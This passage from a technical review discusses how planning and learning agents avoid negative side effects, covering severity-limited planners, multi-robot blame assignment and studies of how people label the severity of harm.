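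The user never has to say how many mild side effects are as bad as one severe one. A limit such as "one delivery in ten" may also be easier to state than a penalty. But the planner will cause as much damage as the limit allows whenever doing so lowers the task cost. In the example, raising the severe limit by one percentage point lowers the task cost by 0.08 units, and raising the mild limit by the same amount lowers it by 0.06. The limits therefore imply penalties of 8 for a severe side effect and 6 for a mild one, but these figures come from the lengths of the routes, not from anyone's judgment of how bad the damage is.

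A limit of 10 percent would also let a robot that makes ten deliveries a day do severe damage daily. Each trip gets only one label, so a robot that has dirtied more than a quarter of the rug has no further reason to spare the rest. Discounting also loosens the limits on long trips. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, a limit of 10 percent allows severe damage on roughly one in six 50-step trips.

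### Comparison with the 2020 method

Srivastava and colleagues set both limits to zero and compared their planner with the 2020 lexicographic method. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulated trips that ended with severe damage when the slack was 20 percent.

| Agent | Box-pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only for the task | 95% | 100% |
| 2020 method, learned penalties | 95% | 99% |
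| 2020 method, perfect knowledge of immediate side effects | 95% | 99% |
| Finite state controller | 0% | 0% |

With a slack of 15 percent, the new planner found no plan in box-pushing, but it still prevented all damage in driving.

These results don't show how much the controller's memory contributed, because the 2020 method also failed on immediate side effects, which it was designed to handle. Even with perfect knowledge, it caused them on 97 percent of trips in box-pushing and on every trip in driving. The main reason is its strict limit on the loss in each state. In one small test with a slack of 5, the robot could have prevented all damage by wrapping the box at a cost of 5, but the limit for a single action was 0.05. A fairer comparison would use a method that applies the slack to the whole plan and learns from labels on single actions.

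Srivastava also tried limits above zero, such as 10 percent for severe damage and 20 percent for mild. With eight nodes in box-pushing and seven in driving, the agents avoided all damage even though the limits allowed some. This is surprising because the planner minimizes task cost. Perhaps the controllers overestimated the damage, so the planner counted harmless behavior against the allowance. That would also explain why, at a slack of 15 percent in box-pushing, it found a harmless plan with these limits but no plan with limits of zero. Smaller controllers did worse, and with five nodes the driving agent found no plan for two of the three pairs of limits.

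### Longer memories without grades

A finite state controller needs a model whose states the planner can list. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, replace the controller with a recurrent neural network, which summarizes the past as a list of numbers and can handle continuous movement. The agent uses this summary and its current state to choose each action. An agent that received only the current state couldn't fully satisfy the constraints.

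A later method, *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), gives each step a share of the responsibility. It trains a network to estimate, after each step, the probability that the trip is still acceptable. Suppose this estimate is 0.95 after the first puddle, 0.90 after the second and 0.30 after the third. Dividing each estimate by the previous one gives that step's factor, which is about 0.95 for the second puddle and 0.33 for the third. Multiplying the factors gives the probability for the whole trip, so their logarithms add up. The harm becomes a sum over steps again, but only because each term can depend on everything that happened before it.

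On 12 simulated control tasks, this method learned to stay within limits it was never given. It needed far fewer labels than a competing method with equally little information, and did about as well as methods that were given the costs, the limit or both. The designer sets only the share of trips that must be acceptable, 90 percent in most of the experiments.

Both neural methods learn from two labels, acceptable and unacceptable, so they can't tell mild violations from severe ones. They also assume that later actions can't undo a violation. This is true of a broken bowl but not of the rule about driving fast through puddles on a quarter of the route. A car that does this on two of its first four moves is at 50 percent, but if it avoids puddles for the next 16, it ends at 10 percent.

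### Harm that no agent causes alone

Severity can also depend on other agents. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that push boxes in adjacent rooms with noisy floors. One robot makes negligible noise, but neighbouring robots that push at the same time cause a side effect with a penalty of 10. In a second domain, painting robots block a narrow corridor if more than one enters it. The penalty is 5, or 10 if a person is nearby.

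A label here has to cover what several robots do at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid that is either pushing or not has 50 states. Six such robots have more than 15 billion joint states, but two neighbours have only 2,500. Choudhury and colleagues therefore assume that small, known groups of robots cause the side effects, and that the total penalty is a sum over these groups:

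R(s, a) = Σ R_g(s_g, a_g),

where s_g and a_g are the states and actions of the robots in group g. A simulated person approves or rejects joint actions, and a random forest extends the answers to the others.

Each robot first discards the actions that its slack rules out. The robots then exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected penalty. A rival method divides each group's penalty equally, without this coordination. If two noisy neighbours incur a joint penalty of 10, each gets 5, and both may change their plans even though either could remove the whole penalty by waiting.

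With six robots, coordination prevented about 60 percent of the side effects and equal division about 50 percent. With seven robots, coordination prevented 90 percent, though the robots used 36 percent of their slack on average. Choudhury and colleagues ran these tests with the true penalties. When five robots learned the penalties from answers about random joint actions, they did about as well in box-pushing as with perfect feedback. Learning from answers about their usual trajectories gave erratic results in box-pushing, because those answers covered too few unfamiliar combinations. In the painting domain, learning from either kind of answer eventually halved the side effects.

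### Dividing the blame

Coordinating every action is costly for large teams. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a central monitor that knows the joint penalty and splits it into one penalty for each robot. Every robot can then plan by itself. The monitor considers how far each robot could have lowered the joint penalty R(s) by changing only the things that it controls and that cause the harm. In a warehouse corridor, that means what the robot carries, not where it is. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot i's blame B(i) is

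b(i) = ½ (R* + R(s) − min R(s′)),  B(i) = R(s) · b(i) / Σ b(j),

where R* is the largest possible joint penalty, the minimum runs over the robot's alternatives s′, and the sum runs over all robots j. Suppose three robots block a corridor and both R(s) and R* are 10.

| Robot | Lowest penalty it could achieve | b | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

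The term R* keeps the blame from becoming negative, but it also makes the robots' shares more equal. Robot 3 gets a quarter of the blame even though it can't improve anything. Rustagi and Saisubramanian reduce this problem by replanning only for the robots with the most blame.

The blame covers only situations that arise under the robots' original plans, but new plans may cause harm in other situations. A learned model therefore extends each robot's penalty to those situations, using features such as shelf size and whether the robot is in a corridor. These features don't include the positions of the other robots, so a robot with a large shelf gets the same penalty in an empty corridor as in a crowded one. The robots can plan independently, but some will make needless detours.

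Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested this in simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen and underwater robots that collect samples near coral. The versions with a learned model had the lowest penalties, and computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots as it rose from 10 to 100. With 25 robots, the penalty stopped falling in two of the three domains once half the robots had replanned. That plateau is hard to reconcile with another test, in which replanning for all robots instead of half lowered the penalty by more than 60 percent.

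The joint penalty in these tests grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so each additional robot adds less. In the simplest version, ln(N + 1) for N robots, the first robot adds 0.69 and the eleventh adds 0.09. The puddle example has the opposite pattern, since the first two do no harm and the third does. A logarithmic penalty suits a corridor that is already blocked, but not one that two robots leave passable and a third blocks.

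Neither method for teams keeps a record of the past. Robots may bother nobody if they block a corridor for a minute, but they will bother people if they block it all morning. Learning the difference would require labels for the trajectories of the whole team.

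## Severity judgements from real people

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a program assigned the severity labels using the same definitions of "mild" and "severe" every time. People may be less consistent. Evidence about people's judgements comes mainly from a survey on attitudes to side effects and a study with a physical robot arm.

### A survey about robots and cars

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) asked people about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. They also asked about an autonomous car that gives its passengers a bumpy ride by driving fast through potholes and jolts them by braking hard at stop signs.

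The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 of them, all over 30, because older participants are less likely to game such surveys. After discarding incomplete responses and any submitted in under a minute, they had 180 valid responses for each scenario. Saisubramanian's slides on the survey list 183.

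| Side effect | Share of people who would tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Robot sprays water on the wall | 77% |
| Car gives a bumpy ride over potholes | 88% |
| Car brakes hard at stop signs | 57% |

The researchers, not the respondents, classed the bumpy ride as milder and the hard braking as relatively severe. The answers fit that order overall, but more than half of the respondents would tolerate the hard braking, and about one in eight wouldn't tolerate the bumpy ride. A single yes-or-no label for hard braking, learned from the majority, wouldn't suit the other 43 percent.

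People also rated their tolerance from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car, which sounds like moderate agreement. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the robot, ±0.197, implies a standard deviation of about

0.197 / 1.96 × √180 ≈ 1.35.

If people had split evenly among the five scores, the standard deviation would have been 1.41, and their tolerance for water on the wall varied almost that much. This supports the decision of Saisubramanian and colleagues to let the penalty depend on the user.

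About half of the respondents said the side effects didn't affect their trust in the system. Another 34 percent said their trust in the robot might suffer if the side effects didn't diminish over time, and 43 percent said the same about the car.

Most people were also willing to help. For the robot, 74 percent would put a protective sheet on the surface, and for the car, 92.5 percent would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits its speed. Among those willing, 64 percent would pay 10 dollars for the sheet and 62 percent would pay 50 dollars for the sensor. According to Saisubramanian, people were also willing to give feedback or mark regions where the system can operate safely, but the slides don't give percentages for either.

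All of these answers concern imagined damage, and nobody in the survey labelled an action. Someone who tolerates a splash described in a survey may feel differently about a stain on their own wall. The participants' general willingness to give feedback also doesn't show how many questions they would answer before losing patience.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

The study in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* put people in front of a real robot. The 30 participants were between 18 and 72 years old, and each session lasted about an hour. They first practised approval, corrections, ranking and demonstrations with four questions each. They rated how likely they would be to answer in each format and how much effort it took. Then they trained the arm four times, once with each of these methods, in an order that varied between participants:

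- adaptive feedback selection, where the agent chooses both the states and the format;
- the same method with randomly chosen states;
- the same method with demonstrations as the only format;
- reward inference, the rival method that chooses formats by how reliably the person seems to answer.

After each round of training, the arm carried out the plan it had learned and the participant rated it.

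| Method | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive feedback selection | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Reward inference | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that their method reduced unsafe behavior more than the other methods did, but they don't report a significance test for the penalties. The method's lead over random states and over demonstrations is several times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Its lead over reward inference is 1.17, which is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

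Of the two leading methods, adaptive feedback selection did better on average but was less predictable. With reward inference, the standard error is zero, so every participant's robot incurred a penalty of 5, the same as for one mild side effect. With adaptive feedback selection, some robots must have incurred more than 5, because the standard error could not otherwise have been above about 0.4.

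The article gives total penalties without separate counts of mild and severe side effects, so an average of 10.50 could mean about one severe collision per robot or about two mild ones.

Anand and colleagues did test the ratings for significance. Workload differed between the methods overall (p = 0.014), but the only two methods that differed significantly from each other were random states and reward inference, with random states being less work (p = 0.033). The study therefore doesn't show that adaptive feedback selection is less work than any of the alternatives. Participants rated the adaptive robot significantly more competent than the robots trained with random states (p = 0.002) or with demonstrations only (p < 0.001), but not significantly more competent than the one trained with reward inference. Among the four formats, the only significant difference in workload was between approval,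 at 2.11, and demonstrations, at 2.62 (p = 0.026).

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well the agent's questions matched their own views. Adaptive feedback selection averaged 3.79 for its choice of formats and 3.14 for its choice of states, and the methods didn't differ significantly. Both averages are below 4, the middle of the scale, so people didn't generally agree that the critical states were the important ones. Anand and colleagues nonetheless take these ratings as a sign that people found the questions relevant.

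Two smaller studies came first. In one, 12 people gave feedback to a simulated agent in a grid world. They reported that the adaptive method asked intelligent questions about the right states, and Anand and colleagues say the agent learned which formats each person preferred. The article doesn't name the formats used in this pilot, so it isn't evidence that people can grade severity. In the other study, 10 people tried the task with the arm. Their comments led the researchers to simplify the survey questions and add examples of safe and harmful movements.

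### What the arm study leaves untested

Those examples gave the participants some guidance about which movements counted as harmful. The experimenters also decided how harmful those movements were, and the four formats don't record severity. A participant who thought that hitting a glass vase was severe whatever the arm was carrying had no way to say so. The penalties in the table follow the experimenters' definitions, so acting on this participant's view would not have lowered a robot's penalty. The study is evidence about how an agent should ask questions, but not about how people grade harm.

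The study also provides little evidence about whether people's answers are accurate, as the adaptive method assumes. In the December 2024 version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian said they planned to validate their assumptions with user studies. The 2026 article doesn't report how often participants' answers matched the experimenters' labels, although the experimenters could have compared the two. It acknowledges that biased feedback can mislead the robot and cause side effects, but leaves detecting and correcting such biases to future work.

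### When careful people disagree

A program with fixed definitions can be accurate or inaccurate, but people's labels can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose every kind of damage has a hidden severity score, and a dented cardboard box has a score of 2. One person calls anything between 1 and 3 mild, a second calls anything above 1.5 severe, and a third doesn't mind anything below 2.5. They will label the dent "mild", "severe" and "none", and each label will correctly report how much that person minds.

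Methods for combining unreliable labels, such as the Dawid-Skene algorithm, handle disagreement about severity badly because they assume there is one true label. If most members of a household don't mind water on the wall, the one who does will look like a poor labeller. An agent could avoid this by learning a separate penalty function for each person, but each person would have to answer more questions, and a robot that serves the whole household would still need a rule for choosing whose penalties to use.

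Before choosing a remedy, a designer would want to know how much people disagree. The share of matching labels is misleading because most moves are harmless. Suppose two people label 100 moves and each calls 90 harmless and 10 severe. They agree on 85 harmless moves and 5 severe ones, so 90 percent of their labels match. But if they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have matched 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

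κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lower figure gives a better idea of the problem, since the two people agree on only 5 of the 15 moves that either of them called severe.

### Mistaken beliefs

People with the same tolerance can also give different labels because they expect different things to happen. An owner who thinks a plastic bowl is glass will call a collision with it severe. The agent will learn that the owner minds such collisions, when the owner is only wrong about what the bowl is made of.

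Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs change people's feedback. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped to plan routes for a cartoon elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The experiment had four steps:

1. Each participant saw maps that looked either grassy or icy.
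2. A randomly assigned text then said either that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe, or that the ground was slippery and sloped toward the holes.
3. The participant rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along an edge.
4. The participant gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, correcting a route by dragging points on it, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again.

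The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether their beliefs were right. The researchers scored each answer by how close it came to the best routes for slippery ground rather than for stable ground.

The text changed this score by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. Shaheen and colleagues then estimated how much of the change came from the participants' stated beliefs. On the grassy maps, the text moved the belief rating by 1.33 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief moved the feedback by 0.45. Multiplying the two attributes 0.59 standard deviations of the change to beliefs, which leaves 0.48 for other causes. On the icy maps, beliefs accounted for 0.33 and other causes for 0.66.

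Some of the remainder may come from people doing what they thought the text was meant to make them do. The researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of recommending a route. A single rating of one path may also have missed some of what a participant believed.

The effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. This is a problem for adaptive feedback selection, because changing the format can correct distortions caused by one format, but not a false belief that affects the person's answers in all of them. The owner of the plastic bowl, for example, will reject moves toward it, correct them and rank them last. Since these answers are consistent, the agent will soon learn to predict them and stop asking.

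Wrongly labelling a collision harmless is also easier to correct than wrongly labelling it severe, because the first broken bowl may reveal the error. If the collision is wrongly labelled severe, the robot will avoid the bowl and nobody will see that it would have survived. Shaheen and colleagues similarly note that cautious users may never let an agent take the action that would show them what happens.

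The experiment used a simple grid and unambiguous instructions, so everyday misconceptions may have smaller effects. Showing people the consequences could also help, but simulated moves like those in the arm study show only that the arm touches a bowl, not whether the bowl would break. A more direct remedy would be to ask people separately what they expect to happen and how much they would mind it.

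### Thresholds that move

The same person may also judge the same damage differently on different occasions. On the icy maps, participants' feedback was 0.17 standard deviations more cautious in the first game than in the third (p = 0.009). The order of the games was random, so the kind of feedback doesn't explain this difference, but fatigue or practice might. On the grassy maps, Shaheen and colleagues found no significant effect of order.

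This is a small change, but the session took only 25 minutes on average, whereas the owner of a household robot might label its actions over several months. The answers about trust in the 2021 survey suggest that people can lose patience. Someone who calls water on the wall mild in the first week may call it severe in the tenth, although each splash does the same damage. An agent that trains on both early and late answers without accounting for when they were given will treat the change as conflicting data.

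Asking the same person again about a few earlier moves would reveal such changes. It would also help to distinguish them from disagreement between people, because both answers would come from one person. The severity-label papers don't describe any checks of this kind.

### Anchored severity classes

Part of the inconsistency comes from the words themselves, since "mild" and "severe" have no fixed meaning. Safety engineers reduce this problem by anchoring each severity class to a description of its consequences. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety (2012), has four classes:

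| Class | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | death or permanent total disability | at least $10 million |
| Critical | permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | at least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | no lost working day | less than $100,000 |

The standard also describes environmental damage for each class, and meeting any one of the criteria is enough.

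ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, considers only harm to people. Its severity classes are S0 for no injuries, S1 for light to moderate injuries, S2 for severe injuries that the person will probably survive, and S3 for fatal injuries or ones the person may not survive. Its guidance links these classes to a medical scale of injuries from 0 to 6. For example, a hazard belongs in S2 if it has more than a 10 percent chance of causing an injury of level 3 or higher and doesn't qualify for S3.

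Anchors like these make a label depend less on the labeller's patience. Two people who expect the same injury should choose the same class, and they should choose it again next year. Both standards also rate the likelihood of harm separately from its severity. Without that separation, a person might call a move past a valuable glass bowl mild because the arm will probably miss it. The agent couldn't distinguish that label from a mild label for a move that is certain to hit a cheap bowl.

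People still have to predict what will happen, so a false belief leads to the wrong class with or without anchors. Anchored classes also contain value judgements, such as putting a loss of a million dollars in the same class as a permanent partial disability. But a committee makes these judgements once, instead of every labeller making them anew.

Neither standard would directly help a household robot. A dirty rug, a dented box and a broken vase would normally all be negligible under MIL-STD-882E, and all S0 under ISO 26262 if nobody gets hurt. A bumpy ride and a sudden jolt would also both be S0 if they injured nobody, although the survey found that the shares of people who would tolerate them differed by 31 percentage points.

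A designer would therefore need to define each label more precisely. "None" could mean that the damage leaves no trace, "mild" that one person can repair it in ten minutes, and "severe" that repair takes longer or is impossible. The severity-label papers don't compare labels defined this way with undefined ones, so it is unclear how much the definitions would improve agreement.

Anchored labels would also describe the damage, whereas the original purpose of asking people was to find out how much they mind it. An owner who hates water on the wall would have to label a splash that dries without a trace as "none". An agent could keep both kinds of information by using anchored labels for the damage and letting each owner set the penalty for each class. Two households could then share their labels and still get robots that take different routes. But the owner of an heirloom vase would still need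 a way to tell the robot that this vase matters more than the others.
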